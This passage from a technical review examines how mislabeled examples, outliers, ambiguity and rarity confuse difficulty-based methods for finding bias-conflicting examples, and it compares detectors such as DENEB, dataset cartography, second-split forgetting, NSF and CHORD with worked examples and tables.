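Many of the harmful face images that Jain and colleagues inspected had wrong labels. A wrong label makes an example hard to fit whether or not the dataset contains a shortcut, and so do several other flaws and peculiarities. A method that looks for bias-conflicting examples among the hard ones will also select these examples.

### Six causes of difficulty

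Mislabeled examples are hard because they contradict similar examples with correct labels. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) found several in SST-2, a set of sentences about films, each labelled positive or negative. One, "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", is labelled negative.

Outliers don't belong to the task. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) made some in *Dissecting Sample Hardness* by replacing handwritten digits with photographs from CIFAR-10. These photographs show no digit, so a network can only memorise their labels.

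Other inputs are ambiguous. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which a model completes a sentence with one of two names. Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot and Samuel can't, and the model must choose who has to be at work at 10 am. The recorded answer is Aaron, but Samuel is just as plausible. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like MultiNLI, human annotators disagreed more often about examples for which the network assigned the recorded label a low probability.

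Rare but valid subtypes are hard because the training set contains few of them. Maini and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20, each with five subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network learned images from the smaller subclasses later. Maini and colleagues varied which subclasses were small across 20 random versions of the dataset, so the delay reflects rarity rather than image content.

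Poor image quality hides the core feature. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) measured how uncertain a group of networks was about each CIFAR-10 test image. The most confusing images included planes with no wings or tail in view.

Finally, some classes are harder to tell apart than others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) found that a ResNet-18 separated flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but was much less accurate at separating insects from other invertebrates.

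An image can be hard for several reasons at once. A landbird on water has a misleading background, but it is also a rare subtype, so part of its difficulty may come from its rarity.

### Wrong labels and misleading shortcuts

Label noise is a particular problem for debiasing because the usual remedy for noise is to give hard examples less weight, while the usual remedy for a shortcut is to give them more. Ahn and Yun (2022) studied datasets with both problems in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*.

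The invented numbers below show how loss fails to distinguish the two. Suppose the background shifts a network's score by 3 towards the bird usually found there, and the bird itself shifts it by 1 towards the correct class.

| Image | Recorded label | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Landbird | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Landbird on land | Waterbird (wrong) | 4.02 | 0.09 |
| Landbird on water | Landbird | 2.13 | 0.37 |
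| Landbird on water | Waterbird (wrong) | 0.13 | 0.37 |

A typical landbird with a wrong label has the highest loss, higher than the correctly labelled landbird on water. The mislabelled landbird on water looks easy because its label matches its background. Prediction entropy doesn't use the recorded label, so it is higher for both images in which the bird and background don't match.

Mislabeled examples can outnumber bias-conflicting ones. In one version of Colored MNIST, Ahn and Yun made 1% of the images bias-conflicting and gave 10% a random label. A random label is correct one time in ten, so 9% of the labels were wrong. A detector that relied only on colour would misclassify about 9.9% of these images, and only one in eleven of these errors would be a correctly labelled bias-conflicting image.

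Ahn and Yun found the same confusion in the scores of real methods. Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and a related method called Disen all gave mislabeled bias-aligned images scores that overlapped with those of clean bias-conflicting ones. Entropy, taken from a network trained with the GCE loss, separated bias-aligned from bias-conflicting images whether or not their labels were correct. As Ahn and Yun added noise to the published setups, the three label-based methods began to perform worse than ordinary training, while a method that sampled examples in proportion to their entropy continued to perform better.

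Their full method, DENEB, has three stages. It first trains a biased network, which after a warm-up trains only on examples that, judging by their losses, are probably both clean and bias-aligned. It then computes the entropy of this network's prediction for every example. Finally, it trains a second network on examples drawn in proportion to their entropy, with a loss that limits the effect of wrong labels. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets. The last percentage after a dataset's name is the share of random labels. Where Ahn and Yun set the share of bias-conflicting images, that percentage comes first.

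| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | GCE alone | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (1%, 10%) | 39.2 | 29.9 | 63.2 | 19.5 | 91.8 |
| Colored MNIST (5%, 50%) | 70.1 | 58.0 | 77.2 | 73.5 | 94.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (1%, 10%) | 25.4 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 25.0 | 26.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (5%, 50%) | 31.9 | 29.7 | 24.5 | 30.7 | 35.3 |
| BAR (10%) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 56.4 | 62.3 |
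| BFFHQ (10%) | 71.4 | 54.4 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 75.2 |

Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training (ERM) in every row, by 17 points on BFFHQ. It had beaten ordinary training by 24 points in Nam and colleagues' own test on Colored MNIST, which had the same share of bias-conflicting images but no added noise. Just Train Twice still beat ordinary training in three rows, so label noise doesn't always cancel the benefit of a label-based method.

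However, the table probably overstates the damage from noise. Ahn and Yun chose every method's settings by accuracy on a validation set with the same bias and noise as the training data. Liu and colleagues had found that choosing settings by average accuracy put both methods below ERM even without added noise. The experiment with the published settings is better evidence, because only the noise changed. DENEB's advantage is 53 points in the first row but 0.6 points in the third, which is about as much as results vary between runs.

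Cleaning the labels first doesn't solve the problem. Ahn and Yun ran several noise-removal methods on biased data. The methods removed nearly all of the roughly 5,000 mislabeled images, but also many of the bias-conflicting ones. When Ahn and Yun gave the bias-conflicting images 50 times the usual weight, the same methods kept those images and still removed the noise. This weighting requires knowing which images are bias-conflicting. They therefore recommend debiasing before denoising.

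### When entropy fails

Entropy helps only if the network gives some weight to the core feature. If the network in the bird example ignored the bird, all four images would have an entropy of 0.19 and the score would be useless. The score would also fail if the network were trained until it had memorised its data, because it would then be confident about every image.

Şimşek and colleagues found real cases of the first failure. Their confusion score is the entropy of several networks' averaged predictions, averaged again over training epochs. Planes photographed over the sea scored among the lowest, because the networks confidently took them for ships. The images with the highest scores lacked clear features of their class or had unusual colours or backgrounds. A search for bias-conflicting examples by high entropy would find these images and miss the planes. Entropy therefore helps with the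 problem of wrong labels, but not with ambiguity or poor image quality.

Ahn and Yun also spread their noise evenly over the data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a harder test, in which up to 60% of the labels in minority groups are wrong and all others are correct. If 60% of the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds were mislabeled, about 34 would be labeled "landbird". Their labels would agree with their backgrounds, so a network that relied on the background would fit them quickly, and a search among high-loss examples could find at most the other 22. The paper also notes that standard benchmarks already contain wrong labels. In one version of Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, and Waterbirds contains some accidental errors.

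### Mislabeled images in Sebra's ranking

Kappiyath and colleagues show example classes from the image dataset Living17 in which Sebra ranked mislabeled images and outliers at the hard end. They give no counts, so it is unclear how much of the hard end these images fill. They present helping people find and remove bad data as a second use for Sebra.

A landbird on land that is mislabeled "waterbird" is hard to learn, even though it has the usual background for its species. Such examples fit poorly with the two-way link between hardness and spuriosity in the Hardness-Spuriosity Symmetry.

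Counting only cues that agree with the recorded label could preserve the link between hardness and low spuriosity. The mislabeled landbird would then have a spuriosity of zero, and an outlier might also contain none of the usual cues. This would not help with blurred but correctly labeled images. It would also make low spuriosity less useful, because the ranking is meant to find images that help a model learn the core feature, and a mislabeled bird trains the model to associate that feature with the wrong class. In Sebra's contrastive stage, mislabeled images at the very end of the ranking could serve as targets for much of the class.

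### Tools for separating the causes

Dataset cartography (Swayamdipta et al.) describes each training example by two numbers. Confidence is the mean probability that the network assigns to the example's recorded label across training epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability.

| Probability of the recorded label over four epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
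| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.33 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" here means only that the network wavers, whatever a person would think of the example.

To see how wrong labels affect confidence, the team flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training data, choosing examples that had been easy. After retraining, the flipped examples had clearly lower confidence. A simple classifier that used confidence alone separated them perfectly from unflipped examples in a balanced test. Applied to the original SNLI data, the classifier flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples. Two members of the team then relabeled a sample without seeing the recorded labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. The figures for WinoGrande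 were 67% and 13%, but they are less certain because the paper describes a sample of 50 flagged examples from a set of only 31.

The hard region was still useful for training. On WinoGrande, a model trained on the third of the data with the lowest confidence reached 87.2% on a separate test set, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for all the data. The most ambiguous third did slightly better, at 87.6%.

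Cartography has no region for bias-conflicting examples. If the network learns such an example halfway through training, the example's probability would start low and end high, so it would count as ambiguous. If the network never learns it, it would fall in the hard region with the mislabeled examples.

Maini and colleagues instead measure how quickly a network forgets an example. They split the training data randomly into two halves, train a network on the first half until it classifies every example in that half correctly, and then continue training on only the second half. A first-half example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch in this second stage after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

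The network forgets mislabeled examples first, because the second half contains many similar examples with correct labels, which push its prediction towards the right answer. It forgets rare examples slowly, because they have little in common with the second half. It doesn't forget complex examples, which are harder to learn but resemble many examples in the second half. Maini and colleagues proved versions of these statements for a linear model with many more inputs than training examples.

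Maini and colleagues tested several scores as detectors of wrong labels in CIFAR-10 after mislabeling 10% of the images. They measured AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random mislabeled example as more suspicious than a random correct one. The AUC was 0.94 for second-split forgetting time, 0.74 for the epoch at which the network learned an example for good, and 0.58 for the number of forgetting events during ordinary training. However, the total probability of the recorded label over training, which is essentially cartography's confidence, reached 0.95 without a second stage of training. On CIFAR-100, the number of forgetting events had an AUC of 0.30, worse than chance. They suspect that the network learns mislabeled examples so late that it has few chances to forget them.

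Second-split forgetting scores alone can't distinguish bias-conflicting examples from mislabeled ones. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to separate horses from planes, the examples it forgot earliest included planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. This probably happens for the same reason that the network forgets mislabeled examples: the second half of the data contains many planes against blue sky, and training on them pushes predictions for every image with a blue background towards "plane". Somebody who looks at the forgotten images can see which are mislabeled and which are bias-conflicting, and may discover the shortcut that way.

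The detector in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* probably has the same weakness. It flags training examples whose predictions change under a fixed perturbation. The reasoning is that the network learns one shared rule for the examples that fit the shortcut but fits each of the others individually, which makes their predictions more fragile. A network also has to fit mislabeled examples individually, so the detector should flag many of those too.

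Seedat and colleagues compared 13 difficulty scores on eight kinds of hardness, in more than 14,000 experimental setups. They group the kinds into three categories:

- Mislabeling changes the label but not the input. The errors may be uniform, may depend on the class, or may depend on the individual input, as when a badly written 1 gets the label 7.
- Outliers lie outside the range of valid inputs. They may be near it, like a digit with added noise, or far from it, like a photograph among digits.
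- Atypical examples are valid but rare, such as an object seen from an unusual angle.

Uniform label errors and distant outliers were fairly easy to detect with the scores. Atypical examples and label errors that depended on the input were harder to detect, and all the scores became less reliable as the share of hard examples grew. Scores based on the network's confidence during training, including cartography's, were the best general choice.

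A landbird on water would count as atypical in this scheme, and Seedat and colleagues' advice to keep atypical examples, and perhaps collect more, suits it well. But they made their atypical images by shifting or enlarging ordinary ones, so the results don't show how well any score finds an example with a misleading cue. They also point out that the scores can't identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains. Of the tools described here, only the entropy of a biased network separates bias-conflicting examples from mislabeled ones, and it does so only when the network's confidence in the shortcut isn't too high.

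### Difficulty gaps in balanced data

Some groups can be harder to learn than others even when no feature is spurious and all groups are the same size. Bell and Sagun built a two-class task from CIFAR-100 in which the network had to separate flowers from aquatic mammals in one half of the data, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the other. A ResNet-18 learned the first half much faster. It eventually classified all the training images correctly, but its test accuracy stayed lower on the second half.

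They then asked how much of such a gap comes from training on both groups together. The estimated disparity is the difference in test accuracy between two models, each trained and tested on a different group. The observed disparity is the same difference for a single model trained on both. The amplification factor k is the observed disparity divided by the estimated disparity. It was 1.19 (± 0.12) for ResNet-18 and 0.84 (± 0.04) for LeNet, a small early convolutional network. A 10-point gap between separately trained models would therefore become about 12 points with ResNet-18 and 8 with LeNet. LeNet's lower factor isn't necessarily an advantage, since the simpler models had poor accuracy overall.

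The factor for ResNet-18 peaked at about 1.2 early in training and fell to slightly above 1. Difficulty scores often come from this early stage, so they may exaggerate gaps between groups. The gaps are also hard to predict from the data alone. The distance between the average images of two classes explained only about 6% of the variation in how accurately ResNet-18 separated them.

Bell and Sagun found similar accuracy gaps in photographs of people. They trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age on FairFace, giving each annotated racial group the same number of images and the same distribution of ages. Accuracy was lowest for faces annotated as black, and in all but one comparison the gap was larger than training on each group separately would predict. Including 1.6 times as many images of this group reduced the gap, and sampling its existing images twice as often reduced it somewhat less.

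Giving extra weight to a hard group can therefore raise its accuracy even when there is no shortcut linking the group to the label.

### Agreement between runs and architectures

Random variation also affects how hard an example appears. When Kwok and colleagues compared batches of five training runs, some examples moved much further in rank between batches than the typical example did. The 95% interval reached 10–40% of the dataset, or 5,000 to 20,000 places in CIFAR-10. Combining many scores into one measure of what they share didn't reduce this noise, so additional runs are more useful than additional scores.

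Some hardness scores are more stable between runs than others. Seedat and colleagues found that rankings based on confidence, loss or distance in an embedding changed least. Maini and colleagues found a correlation between runs of 0.81 for second-split forgetting time and 0.52 for the epoch of learning.

Changing the architecture has a more systematic effect. According to *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), prediction depth agrees closely between random seeds and between similar networks, such as two convolutional ones, but less well between convolutional and non-convolutional networks. Kwok and colleagues found that, for most difficulty scores, the scores of just eight images were enough to tell whether a network was a ResNet or a VGG, which are both convolutional. These eight images were visibly harder than those whose scores hardly changed, so the choice of architecture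 may matter most for hard examples, which are the ones used to search for bias-conflicting examples.

Averaging over several runs, or keeping only the examples that every run selects, as Jung and colleagues did, removes much of the random variation. Neither method removes the label errors, because a mislabeled image is likely to be hard in every run.

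## Checking the assumption on a new dataset

A difficulty score can't show why an example is hard, so somebody has to look at some of the examples in a new dataset. The procedure below keeps that work manageable.

1. Name the candidate shortcuts.
2. Estimate how common each one is and how strongly a network responds to it.
3. Score the difficulty of every training example over several runs.
4. Annotate a sample from each difficulty band, noting whether the shortcut is present and whether the label is right.
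5. Compute precision, recall and lift, which is precision divided by the share of bias-conflicting examples in the whole dataset.
6. Retrain on the hard examples and compare worst-group accuracy with that of a random subset of equal size.

### Candidate shortcuts

People who know how the data were collected can often guess the likely shortcuts, and automated tools can add to their list. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes such a tool for images. A multimodal model captions each image, a language model extracts the objects, descriptions and settings mentioned in the captions, and a clustering step merges words with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television". Each image is then labelled for the presence or absence of each candidate shortcut, so one can count how often each candidate occurs in each class. Captions leave things out, so the counts need checking by hand.

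*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts from a model's errors. Annotators see an image, a question about it, the model's answer and the right answer, and then edit a list of suggested shortcuts. They can also generate new images to test the suggestions. This method will not find a shortcut that causes no errors on the available data.

A third approach clusters heatmaps of the image regions a network relies on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tried it on nine dataset versions and got usable group labels for five. Some of these needed extensive tuning, and according to the study, somebody who didn't already know the shortcut probably couldn't have found the same clusters.

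### Frequency and strength

A shortcut's effect depends on both its strength and its frequency, so it helps to estimate the two separately. Counting the examples that contain the shortcut gives its frequency. To measure strength, one can train a classifier on data in which two features always occur together, then test it on data in which they disagree, as Murali and colleagues did with stacked images.

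Suppose a company wants to detect complaints among its emails, and most complaints are long. It builds a training set in which every complaint is long and every other email is short. It then tests the classifier on short complaints and long non-complaints, and records the log-odds of the answer that fits the content. These are positive when the classifier prefers that answer. If they average −1.8 on the short complaints and +0.6 on the long non-complaints, the mean of these two averages is −0.6, so the classifier follows length more than content.

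If there are several candidate features, the company can run this contest for each pair and then give each feature a single strength, chosen so that the differences between strengths match the measured averages as closely as possible. Chess ratings work in a similar way. The reverse pairing, where the complaints in training are short and the other emails are long, is also worth running because it may give a different winner.

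The contest should use the kind of classifier that the company will deploy, because a fine-tuned language model and a simple classifier trained on its internal activations may rely on different features. The strengths are also measured under a perfect correlation, so they don't show what the classifier will do if only 80% of complaints are long.

If a candidate feature is weak, hardness may be a poor indicator of which examples contain it, as with the eyeglasses in CelebA. The remaining steps will probably confirm this.

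### Scores and annotations

The difficulty scores should come from the architecture that the final model will use. Kwok and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different models, because most examples' scores depended on the model. Ranks also shift between runs, so a few broad difficulty bands are more reliable than exact ranks. Comparing scores from two separate batches of about five runs each shows how much the hardest band changes by chance.

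Saving scores from several points in training is useful because the gap in scores between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples can appear and then disappear. The same annotations can test the scores from every point, as long as each annotated example is weighted by the inverse of its probability of being selected for annotation.

Annotators should not see the difficulty scores, and they should decide on the correct label before they see the recorded one. They need to annotate easy examples as well as hard ones. Annotating only the hard band gives its precision but not its recall, which also depends on how many bias-conflicting examples lie outside it.

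### A worked example

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 examples, 500 are bias-conflicting and another 400 are mislabeled. The hardest 1,000 examples include 300 of the bias-conflicting ones and 360 of the mislabeled ones.

| | Whole dataset | Hardest 1,000 | Share of hard set | Lift | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-conflicting | 500 | 300 | 30% | 6.0 | 60% |
| Mislabeled | 400 | 360 | 36% | 9.0 | 90% |
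| Everything else | 9,100 | 340 | 34% | 0.4 | 4% |

Hard examples are six times as likely as random ones to be bias-conflicting, but 70% of the hard examples are not, and the hardness score detects wrong labels better than it detects misleading shortcuts. The assumption therefore has less support than the sixfold difference suggests.

Giving each hard example 20 times the usual weight would raise the bias-conflicting examples' share of the total weight from 5% to 21%, but it would also raise the mislabeled examples' share from 4% to 25%. If people first reviewed the 1,000 hard examples and removed the 360 mislabeled ones, precision would rise to 47%.

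Even at 30% precision, difficulty is a useful guide for annotators. To find 60 bias-conflicting examples, they would need to check about 200 from the hard set, compared with about 1,200 chosen at random.

In practice, one has to estimate the figures in the table from a sample, and precision is much easier to estimate than recall. Annotating 200 of the hard examples would find about 60 bias-conflicting ones and put precision between roughly 24% and 36% (a 95% interval). The other 9,000 examples contain only 200 bias-conflicting ones, so a sample of 300 would include about seven. That is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 85 to 430 among the 9,000. Even if the count of 300 in the hard set were exact, recall could then be anywhere from 41% to 78%. Annotating 1,200 of the 9,000 instead would narrow the range to about 50% to 69%.

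A high lift can also come from class sizes alone. Suppose the 10,000 examples are 8,000 landbirds, 2% of them on water, and 2,000 waterbirds, 17% of them on land. That again makes 500 bias-conflicting examples. If the network finds waterbirds hard because they are rare, the hardest 1,000 might be 900 random waterbirds and 100 random landbirds. About 155 of these would be bias-conflicting, a lift of 3.1, even though difficulty is unrelated to background within each class. The lift should therefore be computed separately for each class.

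### Retraining

The hard set in the table has six times as many bias-conflicting examples as a random subset of the same size, and nine times as many wrong labels. Only retraining can show which of these matters more for the next model. Precision and recall don't measure it, and Dharmasiri and colleagues found that the subsets with the lowest bias levels could produce some of the least robust models.

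The random subset should have the same number of examples from each class, and both models should train for the same number of steps, over several runs. Comparing more than one subset size is best, because which model performs better can change with the size.

This comparison needs a test set with enough bias-conflicting examples. If the smallest group has 50 test images and the model gets 70% of them right, the 95% interval is about 13 points either way, compared with about 6 points for 200 images. Searching for these images by difficulty would make the test group harder than it should be, so it is better to find them by the shortcut feature itself, for instance by searching captions.

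Small validation sets cause a similar problem when used to choose a model. In the reproducibility study, most validation sets had only two images from each minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one dataset, a correction method's average accuracy over the groups rose from 79.6% to 86.8% when imperfect inferred labels replaced the true ones. The study attributes such results to unreliable model selection.

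The annotations from the earlier steps may also be enough for a method that needs a few labels. On Waterbirds, for example, about 120 labeled images were enough to choose the settings of Just Train Twice.

### Separate scores for the shortcut and the core feature

Several newer methods try to replace raw hardness with a more specific signal. Fazla and Hashemi's selection method, for example, has a two-part score that uses a shortcut model and a core model to measure the two kinds of difficulty separately.

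After each epoch of the shortcut model's brief training, every example gets a new weight:

λ = exp(−loss / median loss)

An example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37. At a tenth of the median loss the weight is 0.90, and at five times the median it is 0.007. The model should learn the shortcut first, so examples that don't fit the shortcut soon have almost no effect on training.

The core model then trains on top of the shortcut model's predictions, so it gains little by learning the shortcut again. An example's shortcut score is its average loss under the shortcut model, and its core score is its average loss under the core model.

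| Image | Shortcut score | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible landbird on land | Low | Low |
| Half-hidden landbird on land | Low | High |
| Clearly visible landbird on water | High | Low |
| Half-hidden landbird on water | High | High |
| Landbird on land, labeled "waterbird" | High | High |

These are the scores one would expect if the separation worked perfectly.

The selection method clusters the examples by their losses over all the shortcut model's epochs, using a version of k-means that gives examples with high shortcut scores more influence on the cluster centres. It takes examples from the high-loss cluster first and fills any remaining places by core score. If the subset is at least 40% of the data, the remaining places go to the examples with the lowest core scores. Otherwise the method divides the other cluster into 50 equal bins by core score and draws from each. On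 Colored MNIST, Fazla and Hashemi turned off the binning because the digits' core scores varied too little.

They checked the scores on Waterbirds, where they could separate the birds from the backgrounds. They trained ordinary networks on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone, and used each image's average loss as a reference for bird (core) or background (shortcut) difficulty. The shortcut score had a cosine similarity of 0.823 with background difficulty and 0.568 with bird difficulty. For a biased model trained with generalized cross-entropy (q = 0.7), the figures were 0.769 and 0.637. Among the 100 images with the highest core scores, the core score had a similarity of 0.918 with bird difficulty.

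These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because losses are never negative and so even unrelated scores have a positive cosine similarity (0.5 if both follow exponential distributions). The core scores in the top 100 are all high, and if they were equal, a similarity of 0.918 would mean only that the standard deviation of bird difficulty was 43% of its mean, whatever the order of the images. A plot of the scores by group is better evidence. EL2N and the shortcut score were both higher for bias-conflicting images, while the core score was about the same for all groups.

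The table gives worst-group accuracies for 10% subsets and, for comparison, for class-weighted training on all the data and for a subset chosen with group labels.

| Training data | Waterbirds | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 81.15 | 66.00 |
| Random 10% | 62.15 | 51.07 |
| 10% with the highest EL2N scores | 88.13 | 28.53 |
| 10% chosen by the two-part score | 91.91 | 84.27 |
| 10% with all bias-conflicting images (uses group labels) | 92.67 | 84.00 |

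The two-part score did about as well as the true labels on both datasets, while high EL2N scores helped only on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, images chosen with a ResNet-50 also raised the worst-group accuracy of three networks with different architectures by 8 to 16 points.

A 10% subset happens to suit these two datasets. It holds about 480 images on Waterbirds, which has 240 bias-conflicting images, and 800 on UrbanCars-B, which has 400. If the method finds all the bias-conflicting images, they make up half the subset. Their share is smaller in larger subsets, and worst-group accuracy fell to 83.7% on Waterbirds and 73.9% on UrbanCars-B when the method selected 80% of the data. MetaShift has a larger share of bias-conflicting images (300 of 1,800), and its best result came at 40%. On a new dataset, the annotated sample can be used to estimate the number of bias-conflicting examples and, from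 that, a sensible subset size.

Scoring takes about 1.1 times as much compute as ordinary training, and the final model has to be trained in a separate run. The method uses no group labels. The results changed little when the shortcut model was trained for a twelfth or an eighth of the usual time instead of a tenth.

The method still assumes that the network learns the shortcut first, that the shortcut matches the label in most of the data, and that the labels are clean. A landbird on land labeled "waterbird" would end up in the high-loss cluster, from which the method samples at random. The core score could help, since a mislabeled image should score high on both parts, but a half-hidden landbird on water would too, so people would still have to look at those images.

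### Predictions that change when the image is blurred

The detector in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* works on a fully trained network, whose loss no longer separates the groups. It blurs each training image and flags the image if the predicted class changes. The reasoning is that blurring is less likely to change a prediction based on a rule shared across images than one based on details of a single image. The test needs only two predictions per image and doesn't require choosing a stopping time or a cut-off for a continuous score.

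| Waterbirds group | Training images | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 were bias-conflicting, for a precision of 36.6%, a recall of 70.4% and a lift of about 7. It had lower precision but higher recall than the error set of Just Train Twice on the same dataset, and it found the two bias-conflicting groups about equally well.

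Retraining samples equally often from four sets, the flagged and unflagged images in each of the two classes. The flag rates imply that this raises the share of bias-conflicting images from 5% to about 22%. Worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when retraining sampled equally often from the true groups.

Using this blur assumes that the shortcut is coarser than the core feature. The blur is 21 pixels wide, about a tenth of the image, so it removes fine detail but keeps colour and coarse structure. That suits a dataset where the shortcut is a landscape and the core feature is a bird. If the shortcut were a small watermark and the core feature a large object, the blur would erase the shortcut, and predictions would be most likely to change for bias-aligned images. Anyone who uses the test therefore needs a rough idea of what the shortcut looks like, which is another reason to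 begin by naming candidate shortcuts.

The evidence comes from one dataset, one run and one blur width, and the test probably flags many mislabeled images too.

### Distance to another class

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) average each class's features in a trained network to get the class's centre, then set aside every example closer to another class's centre than to its own. Their method, NSF, then looks for a rescaling of the features that brings the set-aside and remaining examples of each class to the midpoint between the two groups, which should remove the shortcut and leave the core feature. It keeps the set-aside examples that now lie closest to their own class, and trains a new final layer on equal numbers of these and ordinary examples.

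A simple model from the paper shows when this works. Each example has a core feature of +1 or −1 and a shortcut of +B or −B, and a share α of the examples are bias-aligned. With α = 0.95 and B = 1.5, the class centres are at (1.35, 1) and (−1.35, −1), with the shortcut listed first. The table gives each example's squared distance to its own class centre minus its squared distance to the other centre. NSF sets aside the examples for which this difference is positive.

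| Example | With the shortcut | After removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned | −12.1 | −4 |
| Bias-conflicting | +4.1 | −4 |
| Landbird on land, labeled "waterbird" | +12.1 | +4 |

The mislabeled landbird looks even more suspicious than the bias-conflicting example at first, but removing the shortcut doesn't return the model's prediction to the recorded class. In principle, this check can distinguish misleading shortcuts from wrong labels, which raw hardness can't do. It would be worth testing on data with known label errors.

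Li, Liu and colleagues proved that the split is perfect in this model if B²(2α − 1) > 1. This is Fazla and Hashemi's condition for a rising loss on bias-conflicting examples, where the shortcut has strength B² and the core feature has strength 1. The condition requires B to exceed about 1.05 at α = 0.95, but about 2.2 at α = 0.6. Although the method needs no difficulty score, it therefore has much the same weakness as one, and Li, Liu and colleagues name weaker biases as a limitation.

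On Waterbirds, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 91.1%. When NSF learned the rescaling from random examples instead of the two parts of each class, accuracy reached only 74.0%, so the split carries information about the shortcut. But NSF learns its rescaling from the validation data. According to the reproducibility study, evaluations of robust training have often used validation sets with plenty of minority examples, and a new dataset may not have such a validation set.

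*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, aims to reduce the noise in a split based on one network's features. Its method, CHORD, repeats the split in the feature spaces of several pretrained networks. It tests each split in the original network's features and gives more weight to examples that several splits support.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the original network's split alone and 89.1% when splits from six pretrained networks were added. Replacing those six networks' splits with random ones of the same sizes lowered it to 75.3%. Comparing splits from several networks could also help annotators decide which examples to look at first.

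CHORD is still limited to examples that the original network places closer to the wrong class, so the extra networks can't reveal bias-conflicting examples that the original network places correctly. It also requires the original network to have learned the core feature well enough for a new final layer to use it.
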